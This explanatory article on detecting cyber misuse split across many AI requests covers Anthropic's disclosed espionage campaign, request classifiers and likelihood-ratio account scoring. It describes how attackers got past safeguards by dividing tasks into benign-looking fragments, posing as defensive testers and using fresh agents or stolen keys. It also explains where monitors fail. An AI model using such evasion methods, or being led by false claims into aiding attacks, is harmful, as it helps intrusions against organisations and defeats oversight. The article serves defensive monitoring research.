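# Account-level risk scores for detecting cyber misuse split across many AI requests

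## Why a check on single requests misses divided work

Companies that sell access to AI models usually try to prevent their use in cyberattacks with a classifier, a second program that reads each request and estimates how suspicious it looks. A customer can get around it with a split workflow, which is a harmful task divided into requests that each look harmless alone. Account-level risk scoring is a proposed remedy. The provider still scores every request, but it also keeps a running total for each account and acts once enough weak evidence has accumulated. Whether this works depends largely on how fast evidence accumulates on a misusing account and how often an innocent account reaches the same total, either by chance or because its owner does unusual but legitimate work.

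### Divided work in practice

In November 2025, Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, disclosed the best-known case, an espionage campaign it had disrupted. It believes the Chinese state sponsors the group responsible. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted roughly 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and broke into a handful. Its operators had built a framework around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The framework split each attack into technical tasks and gave them to separate instances of Claude, and each task "appeared legitimate when evaluated in isolation". The operators also claimed to work for security firms and told Claude that it was taking part in defensive testing. Most of their tools were standard open-source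 programs for security testing, which fit that story. The attackers' own software tracked each intrusion's progress and combined the results of many sessions. Much of what was plainly criminal, especially the overall plan, was therefore not in the individual tasks that a classifier would read.

It isn't entirely clear how Anthropic noticed the misuse. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) write in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* that the company identified it by combining evidence from separate sessions. Anthropic wrote only that the "sustained nature of the attack" eventually triggered detection. In either case, the evidence seems to have built up over time. The speed of the requests may also have helped, though an attacker who works slowly wouldn't leave that clue. In a shorter summary under the same title as its report, Anthropic put the peak at thousands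 of requests, often several per second, which no human team could match.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes similar cases among operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. An Iranian operator built malware and phishing pages by breaking the projects into individually benign web-development requests. Claude refused nine out of ten of this person's openly malicious requests, but the safeguards "performed less consistently" once the work came in fragments over later, smaller sessions. Anthropic gives no figure for the fragments, which would be a rare measurement from real traffic. A group in Yemen that was developing guided weapons spread its work over many sessions so that no single one showed the full intent. A procurement manager in Moscow who was buying goods in evasion of European trade controls hardly needed to disguise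 anything, since asking for quotes and looking up suppliers is ordinary office work. The last two cases aren't cyberattacks, but they pose the same detection problem. Anthropic caught all of these cases and chose to publish them, so they don't show how many split workflows go unnoticed.

### What a request classifier measures

A request classifier takes one request and returns a number, the request score. The provider chooses a threshold and flags every request that scores above it. The flag may lead to a refusal or only to a closer look.

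In an illustrative example with invented numbers, a classifier marks 22% of attack requests and 2% of ordinary requests "amber", meaning suspicious but not bad enough to refuse. It receives a million requests, of which 1,000 belong to split workflows.

| Illustrative counts | Amber | Not amber | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack requests | 220 | 780 | 1,000 |
| Ordinary requests | 19,980 | 979,020 | 999,000 |
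| All requests | 20,200 | 979,800 | 1,000,000 |

The *base rate* is the share of all requests that belong to attacks, here 0.1%. *Recall* is the share of attack requests that the classifier flags, here 220 out of 1,000, or 22%. The *false alarm rate* is the share of ordinary requests that it flags, here 19,980 out of 999,000, or 2%. Because this rate applies to each request, a customer who sends 50 ordinary requests a day will get about one amber mark a day, and almost every busy customer will get at least one a month. *Precision* is the share of flagged requests that belong to attacks, here 220 out of 20,200, or 1.1%, so a reviewer of the amber requests would read about 91 ordinary requests for each attack request.

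The amber mark multiplies the odds of an attack by 11, since 22% is eleven times 2%. But the odds started at 1 to 999, so they rise only to 11 to 999, a probability of about 1.1%.

Test sets tend to hide this problem because they contain many attacks. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, point out that misuse is rare in the real world but not in a benchmark designed to study it. They avoid the F1 score, a common summary of precision and recall, because it changes with the proportion of harmful cases. Precision measured on a test set that is half attacks is almost no guide to precision on a service where one request in a thousand is an attack.

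### Why a lower threshold doesn't help

If a recall of 22% is too low, the provider can lower the threshold. Suppose this raises recall to 60% and the false alarm rate to 20% per request (illustrative numbers again). The classifier now flags 600 attack requests and 199,800 ordinary ones. A fifth of all traffic is amber, and precision has dropped from 1.1% to 0.3%. The requests just below the old threshold contain a smaller share of attacks than the ones above it, so each reduction in the threshold adds more false alarms for every extra attack request the classifier catches.

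In cybersecurity the trade-off is especially bad, because attack and defense share most of their steps. A company's security team maps its own network, looks for weak points and checks whether leaked passwords still work. A programmer hunting a bug reads logs and may write code that makes a program crash on purpose. An intruder does much the same to someone else's machines. These people differ in permission and purpose, and a single request may not reveal either.

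A better classifier has the same problem. In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) assembled 91 harmful programming tasks that depend on 365 separate functions, then generated 11,393 benign requests for those same functions. They argue that when an attacker and an honest programmer ask for the same thing, better classification of that one request can't distinguish them. Blocking the request may hurt the programmer, and allowing it may give the attacker a necessary part of a harmful task.

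### What experiments on single prompts found

Real fragments may still carry some trace of where they came from. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) measured how much in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, using Llama-Guard-3-8B, a Meta classifier that labels prompts safe or unsafe. They started with two sets of questions on dangerous topics, one that safety-trained models consistently refuse and one that leading models almost always answer. They used a small language model to break questions from both sets into pieces, then tested how well the classifier could identify the pieces from the refused set. They ran the same test on jailbreak prompts, which are written to get a model to answer the refused question itself.

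They measured the classifier's performance by its AUC, short for "area under the curve". The curve plots recall against the false alarm rate at every possible threshold, so the AUC reflects the classifier's whole ranking and doesn't depend on the base rate or on any one threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen safe one, with a tie counting as half. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

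Llama Guard reached an AUC of 0.71 on the jailbreaks and only 0.60 on the pieces. Then the researchers gave the defender a large advantage and trained the classifier on a fifth of the prompts, all made by the same attack methods that it would face in the test. The figures rose to 0.89 for jailbreaks and 0.76 for pieces. So a defender who could study the attacker's exact way of splitting tasks did only slightly better on the pieces than the untrained classifier had done on jailbreaks. Some of the missing accuracy may be out of reach for any classifier, because a piece counted as unsafe on account of the question it came from, whatever its own wording. (The illustrative amber classifier, as it happens, also has an AUC of exactly 0.60.)

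Llama-Guard-3-8B is small and now old, and newer monitors perform much better. Pramod and colleagues used Gemma 4, an open model from Google, to monitor simulated conversations in which a user spreads a harmful task over three to thirteen requests. A monitor given only the assistant's current message had an AUC of 0.904 and caught 78% of the harmful conversations at a threshold that flagged at most 10% of the harmless ones. A monitor given the whole conversation had an AUC of 0.960 and caught 96%.

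The problem remains despite this result. The unit is now a conversation, and the monitor can raise the alarm at any message in it. In many of these conversations the assistant also does something concretely harmful well before the final step, which gives the monitor stronger evidence than an isolated fragment would. And a false alarm rate of 10% per conversation is very high for a real service. If one conversation in 1,000 is harmful, 100,000 conversations produce about 96 hits and 9,990 false alarms, a precision of just under 1%. The comparison between the two monitors is more useful than either figure alone, because it shows that seeing the earlier messages cut misses from 22% to 4%.

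That gain depends on the pieces being in the same conversation. In their 2026 experiments, Brown and colleagues tested one monitor, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, against several forms of attack on security exercises. When all the pieces ran in a single context, the monitor caught essentially every attack at modest false alarm rates. When a controlling program gave each piece to a fresh agent that had no information about the others, the monitor caught about 20%. Those agents also worked under separate accounts, which is a harder problem still, but the monitor would have done no better with a single account because it scored only one context at a time.

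### Keeping a score for each account

The proposal is to keep checking after a conversation ends. The provider adds up the evidence in an account's request scores, and the running total is the account score. Brown and colleagues found in 2025 that judging users by their histories worked better than judging individual prompts.

The illustrative classifier shows why account-level scoring could work even when single-request scores are poor. Suppose an attacker mixes the split workflow into ordinary work, so that one request in five belongs to it (an attack fraction of 20%). Then 6% of the account's requests come up amber (a fifth of 22% plus four fifths of 2%), compared with 2% for an innocent account. Ten requests would be too few to tell the two accounts apart. Over 1,000 requests, the innocent account should show about 20 amber marks and the attacker's about 60, and if requests behaved like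 independent draws, an innocent account would almost never reach 60 by chance. Much of the difficulty is that real requests come in related bunches, and that a professional security tester may well have 6% of requests marked amber all year.

How the misuse began also matters. Some people open an account specifically for misuse. The Iranian operator in Anthropic's 2026 report worked through free accounts in 16 organizations with a single operator each, which appears to fit this pattern. Such an account has no earlier legitimate use to dilute the evidence, so its attack fraction can be high from the first day. But its history is short, and the attacker loses little when the provider closes it.

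Other accounts are used honestly at first and misused later. The nearest example Anthropic describes is a Russian freelance team that built software for an attack drone swarm. The team opened its accounts between late 2025 and early 2026 but began the operation only in mid-May 2026, and it used eight of its nine accounts only for ordinary freelance jobs. The example doesn't fit perfectly, since the team also evaded Anthropic's regional restrictions. A long innocent history can hide the change in use. For illustration, an account might make 10,000 ordinary requests that draw 200 amber marks, then 500 requests at an attack fraction of 20% that draw 30. Its lifetime amber rate is 2.2%, which looks like chance, while its rate over the last 500 requests is 6%, which is too high to look like chance. To catch the misuse, a provider has to detect the change without knowing in advance when it will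 happen.

When someone steals an account's key, the account's history mixes the thief's requests with the owner's. Anthropic describes a French-speaking hacktivist who searched public software packages for exposed API keys, the secret strings that identify a customer's program, and rotated among them so that the traffic blended with that of the rightful owners. Suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters used one stolen key to run attacks for about three weeks. The owner's normal requests keep arriving during such attacks and lower the fraction of requests that are malicious. If the account's score still gets high enough to flag it, the score correctly reflects the attacks but wrongly implicates the customer, who needs a new key and a warning more than a ban. Several people can also share an account without any theft. Another account in the same report turned out to be a reseller's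 relay serving more than a dozen unrelated customers.

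## How much evidence one request carries

An amber mark on one request is weak evidence about the account that sent it. Before a provider can add up hundreds of such marks, it has to know how weak each one is. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when evidence arrives, gives the answer, and it's simplest in terms of odds. For an account that is either running a split workflow or innocent,

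odds of misuse afterwards = odds of misuse beforehand × P(evidence | misuse) / P(evidence | innocent)

where the vertical bar means "given". The fraction at the end is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is under misuse than under ordinary use. It doesn't depend on how common misuse is, since that goes into the odds beforehand.

Now suppose that requests are independent: among innocent accounts, one request's score gives no information about the next one's, and the same holds among misusing accounts. Then the probability of a whole series of scores is the product of the separate probabilities, so the likelihood ratios multiply too. Logarithms turn the product into a sum:

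log-odds afterwards = log-odds beforehand + LLR₁ + LLR₂ + LLR₃ + …

Each LLR is the log-likelihood ratio of one request. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, and each nat multiplies the odds by about 2.7. *The distribution of calibrated likelihood functions on the probability-likelihood Aitchison simplex* (Noé, Nautsch and colleagues, 2025) traces work on this quantity back to I. J. Good and Alan Turing, under the name "weight of evidence".

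### The illustrative classifier in nats

For the illustrative account with an attack fraction of 20%, the two possible results are worth this much:

| Illustrative request | Misusing account | Innocent account | Likelihood ratio | Log-likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amber | 6% | 2% | 3.00 | +1.10 nats |
| Not amber | 94% | 98% | 0.959 | −0.042 nats |

An amber mark multiplies the odds that the *request* belongs to an attack by 11, but the odds that the *account* is misusing the service by only 3, because four fifths of a misusing account's requests are ordinary. In general, if a is the attack fraction and r is the likelihood ratio for the single request, the account's log-likelihood ratio is ln(1 − a + a·r). Here that is ln(0.8 + 0.2 × 11) = ln 3. However harmless a request looks, it can't lower the account's log-odds by more than 0.22 nats (−ln 0.8), because misusing accounts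 send many harmless requests too.

The same arithmetic works wherever many unreliable yes-or-no reports bear on one question. In *Sequential Defense Against Random and Intentional Attacks in Complex Networks* (Chen and Cheng, 2015), each node of a network reports whether it seems to be under attack, and a central computer adds the log-likelihood ratios of the reports. This method also assumes that the reports are independent.

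A request from the misusing account changes its score by an average of 0.06 × 1.10 − 0.94 × 0.042, or +0.0267 nats. A request from an innocent account changes its score by an average of 0.02 × 1.10 − 0.98 × 0.042, or −0.0189 nats. So the misusing account's score tends to rise and the innocent account's tends to fall, both very slowly.

The figure of 0.0267 is the evidence rate, and its general name is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. If P(x) is the probability of a score x from a misusing account and Q(x) its probability from an innocent one, the divergence is

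D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln [P(x) / Q(x)]

summed over all possible scores. It is zero when the two accounts produce the same distribution of scores and positive otherwise. It isn't symmetric. If P and Q trade places, the result is 0.0189, the rate at which an innocent account's total falls.

### What the total has to overcome

Suppose one account in 100,000 misuses the service (another illustrative figure). The odds of misuse before seeing any requests are 1 to 99,999, so it takes ln 99,999 = 11.5 nats of evidence just to make misuse as likely as not. At 0.0267 nats per request, that is about 430 requests. By then the misusing account should have around 26 amber marks, compared with 9 for an innocent account.

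These are averages, and luck matters a lot at this scale. The number of amber marks in 430 requests from the misusing account has a standard deviation of about 5. With 21 marks the total is only 6 nats, and with 31 it's over 17. (A provider that looks at the total after every request, and not once at a fixed point, needs a stopping rule.)

The assumed rate of misuse has a fairly small effect on the number of requests needed. If misuse is ten times rarer than assumed, at one account in a million, reaching the same confidence takes another 2.3 nats of evidence, or about 86 more requests. Going from even odds to 90% confidence takes about as many.

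The same requirement applies to the risk scores that US courts use to help decide whether to detain defendants before trial. Violent re-arrest is rare, and Pollanen (2026) calculates in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* that at a base rate of 3%, a "high risk" label needs a likelihood ratio of at least 32 to be right half the time. Current tools reach roughly 2 to 6. The illustrative amber mark is no better than those tools and starts from far lower prior odds, but the provider can accumulate evidence more easily because it can check hundreds of times. *A defense of Columbo* (2010), an introduction to probabilistic reasoning in forensics, notes that ten independent pieces of evidence with a ratio of 10 each are worth as much as one piece with a ratio of ten billion.

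### Why a raw score isn't a likelihood ratio

The illustrative example gives the true amber rates. A real classifier returns a score such as 0.9, and the provider can't treat that score, or its log-odds, as evidence in nats.

A classifier's output probability reflects the proportion of attacks in its training data. To get the likelihood ratio, the provider has to divide the output odds by the starting odds, which are the odds of an attack in the training data. An output of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1. If half the training examples were attacks, the starting odds were even and the likelihood ratio is 9. If a tenth were attacks, the starting odds were 1 to 9 and the likelihood ratio is 81.

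A classifier's output may also be wrong even for the mix of requests it was trained on, usually because it is too close to 0 or 1. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine safety classifiers on twelve datasets and measured the average gap between a model's stated confidence and how often it was right. Even the best models had gaps of 14.4 percentage points on users' prompts and 11.4 on models' responses. Under jailbreak attacks, the classifier WildGuard still classified prompts very well, but its gap rose to 34.9 points.

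In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) found the same overconfidence in six general-purpose models doing content moderation. Dividing each model's log-odds by one fitted number, its "temperature", cut the calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. The best temperature for Llama-3.1-8B was 9.0, which lowers a raw output of 98.9% to about 62%. These were fairly small models from 2024. A newer monitor may need a milder correction, but the provider would have to measure that.

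Errors that leave the order of requests unchanged don't affect a filter that only ranks them, but an account score adds those errors up. Chen, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support*, a survey of methods for comparing two processes by the sequences they generate, note that estimation errors accumulate along the sequence on the log scale. *Calculating LRs for presence of body fluids from mRNA assay data* (2022) illustrates calibration with a hypothetical model whose likelihood ratios are all ten times too large, an excess of 2.3 nats per observation. Five requests with this error would inflate an account score by 11.5 nats.

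The provider also needs to count unremarkable requests, because their small deductions of 0.042 nats each keep an innocent account's score down. If it counted only the 1.10 nats for each amber mark, an innocent account would gain 0.022 nats per request on average and pass 11.5 after about 520 requests.

### Calibrating request scores

Calibration turns raw scores into log-likelihood ratios. The provider starts with two sets of traffic, one from accounts it has good reason to believe are innocent and one from known misuse. Neither should include requests used to train the classifier, which probably scores those more accurately than new ones. If the two hypotheses concern accounts, the misuse set should contain everything a misusing account sends, including ordinary requests. If it contains only the attack requests, the provider has to assume an attack fraction and apply the formula above.

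All of an account's requests should be in either the training set or the test set, because otherwise the system may perform well merely by recognizing the customer. McCarthy, van Zandwijk and colleagues (2025) split their data by person for this reason in *Forensic Activity Classification Using Digital Traces from iPhones*, which converts the phones' movement records into likelihood ratios for activities such as running or riding a tram. However, they fitted the calibration to scores from the same people whose data had trained the classifier, which Morrison and Poh advise against in *Avoiding overstating the strength of forensic evidence*.

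Binning is a simple way to do the conversion. The provider cuts the range of scores into intervals and, for each interval, divides the share of misuse scores that fall in it by the share of innocent scores that do. Amber and not amber are two such bins. If 600 of 10,000 requests from misusing accounts are amber and 200 of 10,000 from innocent accounts are, the ratio for amber is 3. Finer bins preserve more of the score's information, but each holds fewer examples.

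Platt scaling instead uses logistic regression to fit a straight line, log-odds = α + β × score. The provider then subtracts the log-odds of misuse in the calibration sample. A β below 1 shrinks overconfident log-odds, while α corrects a constant bias such as the factor of ten above. The method estimates only two numbers, so it needs less data than fine bins, but it assumes that a straight line fits. *Calculation of forensic likelihood ratios* (2016) compared this kind of conversion with true likelihood ratios in a simulation and found it appropriate.

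The next step is to check the calibrated scores on new data. Requests with a calibrated score of +1.10 should turn up three times as often in new misuse traffic as in new innocent traffic. Noé and colleagues explain that calculating the log-likelihood ratio of a calibrated log-likelihood ratio gives the same number back. McCarthy and colleagues used a summary measure that is 0 for perfect evidence and 1 for evidence no better than none, and it penalizes confident mistakes heavily. Their most accurate classifiers didn't provide the best evidence. Random Forest with logistic calibration was right 86.6% of the time and scored 0.609, while CatBoost was right 85.0% of the time and scored 0.504. A provider that picks its classifier by accuracy alone could therefore end up with one that provides worse evidence.

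Last, the provider caps extreme values. Suppose 2% of misuse requests score above some level and none of 3,000 innocent requests do. The observed ratio is infinite, but with a sample that size the true innocent rate could easily be as high as 0.1%, so the data support a ratio of about 20, or 3 nats. Morrison and Poh choose the limit less arbitrarily, setting it where one additional misleading result would make the system worse than one that always reports a ratio of 1. A cap also prevents one bad score from being enough to flag an account as misuse. *A defense of Columbo* similarly remarks that ten weak pieces of evidence are more convincing in practice than one strong piece of formally equal weight, because any single piece may turn out to be invalid.

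Rescaling a classifier's scores with a strictly increasing function doesn't make it better at telling attacks from ordinary work. Pollanen proves that such a rescaling leaves the likelihood ratio at every cutoff unchanged. When Brown and colleagues retrained Llama Guard on split tasks in 2025, they also applied Platt scaling, which is a rescaling of this kind, so the higher AUC must have come from the retraining.

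### When misuse examples are few or synthetic

A provider has plenty of traffic that it can assume is mostly innocent, but little confirmed misuse. Suppose it has 50 independent requests from misusing accounts and 3 of them are amber. The observed rate is 6%, but a 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.25% to 16.5%. An amber mark could therefore be worth anything from −0.5 to +2.1 nats, so the provider can't be sure that it counts against the account.

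Morrison and Poh recommend shrinking likelihood ratios toward the neutral value of 1 when samples are small. One of their methods adds a few invented, uninformative data points to the logistic regression, which flattens the line. A ratio closer to 1 is the cautious choice in a court case. In a running total, it's cautious only if the provider shrinks positive and negative values alike, because innocent accounts need the negative values to keep their totals down.

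Synthetic attacks solve the shortage, but a company's own testers, or a model imitating an attacker, may write fragments that are easier to spot than real ones. Suppose the classifier marks 22% of synthetic attack requests amber but only 10% of real ones (illustrative numbers). Then 3.6% of a real misusing account's requests are marked amber, not 6%. If amber marks still count for 1.10 nats and other requests for −0.042, the account's average per request is slightly below zero, so its score doesn't build up. With correct values the score would rise, but it would take about 2,200 requests to reach 11.5 nats.

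Calibration carries over better to some kinds of unfamiliar data than to others. McCarthy and colleagues found that likelihood ratios got only slightly worse on a phone model missing from the training data. But people misusing AI may try to avoid detection, so the results of Liu and colleagues under jailbreak attacks are probably the better guide.

### Requests that resemble one another

The sums so far treat requests as independent, but real requests aren't. An honest developer tracing a crash might spend an afternoon pasting the same suspicious-looking log into request after request, and eleven of twenty requests might be marked amber. Counted as independent evidence, those eleven marks add up to 11.7 nats, enough to raise the odds of misuse from one in 100,000 to even in a single session. If the requests really were independent, an innocent account would produce such a session about three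 times in 100 trillion. Because the eleven marks have the same cause, together they amount to little more than one piece of evidence.

Statisticians who survey patients within clinics or students within classes have the same problem, and they have a formula for it. Let ρ be the correlation between any two scores from the same session. The average of n such scores has a variance 1 + (n − 1)ρ times as large as the average of n independent scores. It is therefore only as precise as the average of

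n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent scores, which is the effective sample size. With ρ = 0.3, twenty requests count as 20 / 6.7, or about three. Making the session longer hardly helps, since at this correlation even an endless session counts as 3.3 requests. If the illustrative misusing account works in sessions like these, it needs roughly 2,900 requests to reach 11.5 nats instead of 430. (The conversion from precision to evidence is exact for normally distributed scores when misuse shifts only their average. For amber marks it's a rough guide.)

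A correlation of 0.3 is an assumption. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* reports that most values in that field lie between 0 and 0.20. Requests about one bug may well be more alike than students in one seminar. But even a tiny correlation matters in a large group. *Type I error control for cluster randomized trials* gives the example of a correlation of 0.01 in clusters of 1,000, which makes the variance eleven times what it would be if the observations were independent. At that correlation, a thousand requests would provide as much evidence as about 91 independent ones.

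One remedy is to score sessions instead of requests. *A defense of Columbo* suggests treating correlated pieces of evidence as one joint event, and a session is a natural candidate. The provider reduces each session to one number, perhaps its count of amber marks, and calibrates that number on whole sessions. If 1% of innocent sessions and 3% of a misusing account's sessions contain at least ten amber marks, the developer's afternoon counts as 1.1 nats of evidence for misuse. But customers decide where sessions begin and end. An attacker's software can open a new one for every request, so the provider may have to group requests by project or by day. Sessions from the same customer will also still resemble one another.

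Discounting is easier. The provider adds up the evidence from the requests as if they were independent and divides the total by a constant. Speech recognition systems have long used a similar method with short, overlapping slices of sound. *Calibration of Phone Likelihoods in Automatic Speech Recognition* (2016) describes scaling down the summed log-likelihoods as a remedy for the correlation between neighboring slices, though it also mentions other explanations. Dividing the developer's 11.7 nats by 6.7 leaves 1.7. But the same discount applies to an attacker whose amber marks come from twenty unrelated sessions, even though that evidence deserves nearly full weight.

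The most exact remedy is to judge each score in light of the ones before it. The log-likelihood ratio of a whole sequence is always a sum of terms like

ln [P(this score | earlier scores, misuse) / P(this score | earlier scores, innocent)]

and this holds with or without independence. Suppose that right after an amber mark, the next request is amber 50% of the time in innocent accounts and 55% of the time in misusing ones. The second mark then adds ln 1.1, or about 0.1 nats, instead of 1.10. Conditioning on an entire history takes a great deal of data, so *Sequential Density Ratio Estimation for Simultaneous Optimization of Speed and Accuracy* (2020) keeps only a fixed number of recent observations. This approach can also pick up evidence that the other two lose. If attack requests come in characteristic bursts, the pattern itself helps to separate the accounts.

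*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to AI agents, using scores from a separate model that judged each step of a task. For each step, the researchers trained a simple classifier to predict from all the scores so far whether the agent would fail, then divided out the starting odds. With only a few hundred labeled tasks, this method beat the raw and calibrated scores on six datasets. Those labels were easy to get because one can check whether an agent's final answer is correct. But a provider may not have a few hundred confirmed misusing accounts with complete histories. Until it does, session scores with a modest discount are probably the safer choice.

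## Rules for combining request scores

A provider could turn many request scores into an account score in several ways, each suited to a different pattern of misuse. It could add log-likelihood ratios, average the scores, keep only the highest one, add up the few highest, or store the requests and have a language model read them.

| Rule | What goes in | What comes out | Pattern it suits | Where it breaks |
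|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | All scores | The average score | A large, steady share of misuse | It doesn't rise with the number of suspicious requests |
| Plain sum | All scores, ideally as log-likelihood ratios | A running total | Many weakly suspicious requests | A long innocent history outweighs recent misuse |
| Maximum | All scores | The highest score | One request that gives the attacker away | Busy innocent accounts eventually have a high score too |
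| Sum of the k highest | All scores | The total of the top k | A few fragments in a long history | Innocent accounts fill all k places in time |
| Language model as reader | The text of the requests, usually a selection | A verdict or a probability | Fragments that look harmful only together | The selection may leave out the fragments that matter |

### Four accounts under four rules

The table below uses the illustrative classifier to show how much the results of the numerical rules can differ. It gives the expected results for four invented accounts, with an attack fraction of 20% during misuse. A request marked amber counts for 1.10 nats and any other request for −0.042. The mean is the share of requests marked amber.

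| Illustrative account | Mean | Sum | Maximum | Sum of the 30 highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Innocent, 1,000 requests | 2.0% | −19 nats | Amber | 22 nats |
| Misusing, 1,000 requests | 6.0% | +27 nats | Amber | 33 nats |
| Innocent, 10,000 requests | 2.0% | −189 nats | Amber | 33 nats |
| Innocent for 10,000 requests, then misusing for 500 | 2.2% | −175 nats | Amber | 33 nats |

The mean separates the first two accounts, but it doesn't reflect how many requests it is based on. Suppose the provider flags every account whose mean is above 4%. An innocent account with ten requests has an 18% chance of at least one amber mark, which would put its mean at 10% or more. An innocent account with 1,000 requests would almost never have a mean above 4%. The provider could vary the limit with the number of requests, but it would then in effect be using a sum.

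According to the Neyman-Pearson lemma, no test with the same false alarm rate catches more misuse than a threshold on the likelihood ratio. If requests are independent, the logarithm of an account's likelihood ratio is the sum of its requests' log-likelihood ratios, so a threshold on the sum is the same test. The lemma assumes that the provider knows the distributions of misuse and ordinary use, and that each account does only one or the other. The last account in the table did both, and its 500 misuse requests added 13 nats to a total that had already dropped to −189. A provider can handle such accounts by limiting how far the total may fall or by counting only recent requests.

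Adding up raw scores between 0 and 1 works less well because ordinary requests never lower the total, which therefore partly measures how much a customer uses the service.

The maximum is useless in this example because about half of innocent accounts have an amber mark after 35 requests. It works only with a much rarer signal. Suppose the illustrative classifier also gave a "red" mark to 5% of attack requests and one in a million ordinary requests. An attacker who hides 40 attack requests among 10,000 would have an 87% chance of getting at least one red mark, compared with 1% for an innocent account with as many requests. Counting amber marks would not help, because the attacker would have about 208 and an innocent account would have 200, give or take 14.

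A well-calibrated sum would do about as well as the maximum on this account, since one red mark would add 5.3 nats to the sum. But the provider would have to check millions of ordinary requests to establish that red marks are so rare. If the provider caps extreme values because it lacks that data, the sum will do somewhat worse.

Statisticians face the same choice when they combine p-values. The p-value of a request would be the probability that an ordinary request scores at least as high. *Choosing Between Methods of Combining p-values* (2017) notes that almost every sensible rule is best for some pattern of signals, so the choice depends on what the provider expects attackers to do. *Heavy-tailed distribution for combining dependent p-values with asymptotic robustness* (2021) describes sums as the classical choice for frequent signals. For weak and rare signals among n tests, taking the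 smallest p-value (equivalently, the highest score) is optimal only if the number of real signals is below the fourth root of n, which means fewer than ten for 10,000 requests.

A method called higher criticism is optimal up to the square root of n, which is 100 here. It checks, for every possible threshold, whether more scores exceed the threshold than chance would explain. These results hold as n grows without limit, so ten and 100 are only rough guides for a real account.

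Adding the k highest scores is a compromise between the maximum and the full sum. It ignores most of the ordinary requests, so they can't cancel out a few dozen fragments. The drawback, shown in the table, is that an innocent account fills 30 places with amber marks after about 1,500 requests, and from then on its total equals an attacker's. The provider therefore needs finer scores than amber or a limit that rises with the length of the history.

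Brown and colleagues used this rule in 2026 to decide when to examine requests more closely. Their monitor groups related requests, adds the k highest suspicion scores in each group and calls a language model if the total passes a limit. It also requires k earlier entries above a certain score, so one extreme score can't trigger the call alone. In simulated traffic with ten benign conversations for every harmful one, the whole system caught 81% to 87% of attack campaigns and refused a request in 2.4% to 3.1% of benign conversations. A monitor that scored each context separately caught 75% at a false alarm rate of 2.7% per conversation. With 100 benign conversations for every harmful one, the whole system caught 66% and the other monitor caught 55%, both at a false alarm rate of 1.5% per conversation. The groups span several accounts, so the results might differ for a rule applied to one account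 at a time.

### Peak plus accumulation

An obvious way to improve the mean is to give recent scores more weight. Corll (2026), in *Peak + Accumulation*, shows why this isn't enough. In Corll's example the weights w rise from 1 for the first turn of a conversation to 2 for the last. If every turn has the same score s, the weighted average is

(w₁s + w₂s + … + wₙs) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ) = s

because s factors out and the weights cancel. Twenty suspicious turns therefore get the same result as one. Nor can a weighted average ever exceed the highest single score, so a conversation in which no turn reaches the limit can't reach it either. Corll tried the method on nine handwritten attacks with a limit of 0.7. Five of them scored between 0.3 and 0.5, although every user turn matched a suspicious pattern.

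Corll's replacement is meant for filters that sit between an application and a model and have no time to consult another model. Such a filter compares each turn with lists of suspicious phrases. A phrase that tries to give the model a new role counts 0.5, and an instruction planted for later use counts 0.4. Claims of authorization and attempts to probe the model's limits count 0.3 each. A turn's score is the sum for the categories it matches, up to 1. The conversation's score is then

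score = peak + 0.45 × match ratio + 0.15 × (categories − 1) + escalation + repetition

- *Peak* is the highest score of any turn.
- *Match ratio* is the share of turns that match at least one pattern.
- *Categories* is the number of different categories matched. This term is zero if there are fewer than two.
- *Escalation* is 0.2 if the scores have risen steadily over at least the last three turns, and otherwise zero.
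- *Repetition* is 0.7 if at least three consecutive pairs of user messages are close copies of each other, and otherwise zero.

The filter blocks a conversation when its score reaches 0.7. A conversation with four turns that each score 0.5 now gets 0.5 + 0.45 = 0.95, so the filter blocks it. A four-turn conversation with one match worth 0.3 gets 0.41 and passes.

The test set had 10,654 conversations. Of the 588 attacks, nine were handwritten, and Corll assembled the other 579 from sentences in WildJailbreak, a public collection of adversarial prompts. Of the 10,066 benign conversations, 10,000 were real ones from WildChat, a public set of ChatGPT logs. The formula caught 90.8% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 1.20% of the benign conversations. That detection rate is probably too high, because Corll picked the attack sentences to fit the categories that the filter looks for. Corll also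 reports a precision of 81.5%, meaning that 81.5% of the flagged conversations were attacks, but attacks made up 5.5% of this test set. If one conversation in 1,000 were an attack, the same rates would give a precision of 7%.

A small change in the weights can change recall a lot. When Corll raised the factor on the match ratio from 0.375 to 0.400, recall rose from 77.4% to 89.8%. At 0.400, a conversation whose every turn matches a category worth 0.3 reaches the limit of exactly 0.7, so a whole class of attacks was caught at once. Log-likelihood ratios avoid this hand-tuning if there is data to estimate them from.

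The formula scores conversations, not accounts, and it wouldn't work well on a long account history. The match ratio is an average, so 400 matches in 400 turns count the same as four in four. In the illustrative example, the ratio would add 0.027 to the misusing account's score and 0.009 to the innocent one's. The peak and the number of categories never fall as the history grows. Once an account has matched all four phrase categories, even months apart, its score is at least 0.5 + 0.45 = 0.95, and the filter blocks the account.

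### A language model as the reader

A language model can read the requests and work out how they might fit together. In *Monitoring decomposition attacks in LLMs with lightweight sequential monitors* (2025), Yueh-Han, Joshi and colleagues tested this within conversations. After each new request, their monitor receives all the user's requests so far and any tool outputs, but not the assistant's replies, and returns a probability that the series as a whole is malicious. Pramod and colleagues describe nine prompts for this monitor. The simplest asks only for the probability. Another has the model list up to five hypotheses about the user's goal, each with its own probability of harm, and takes the highest probability.

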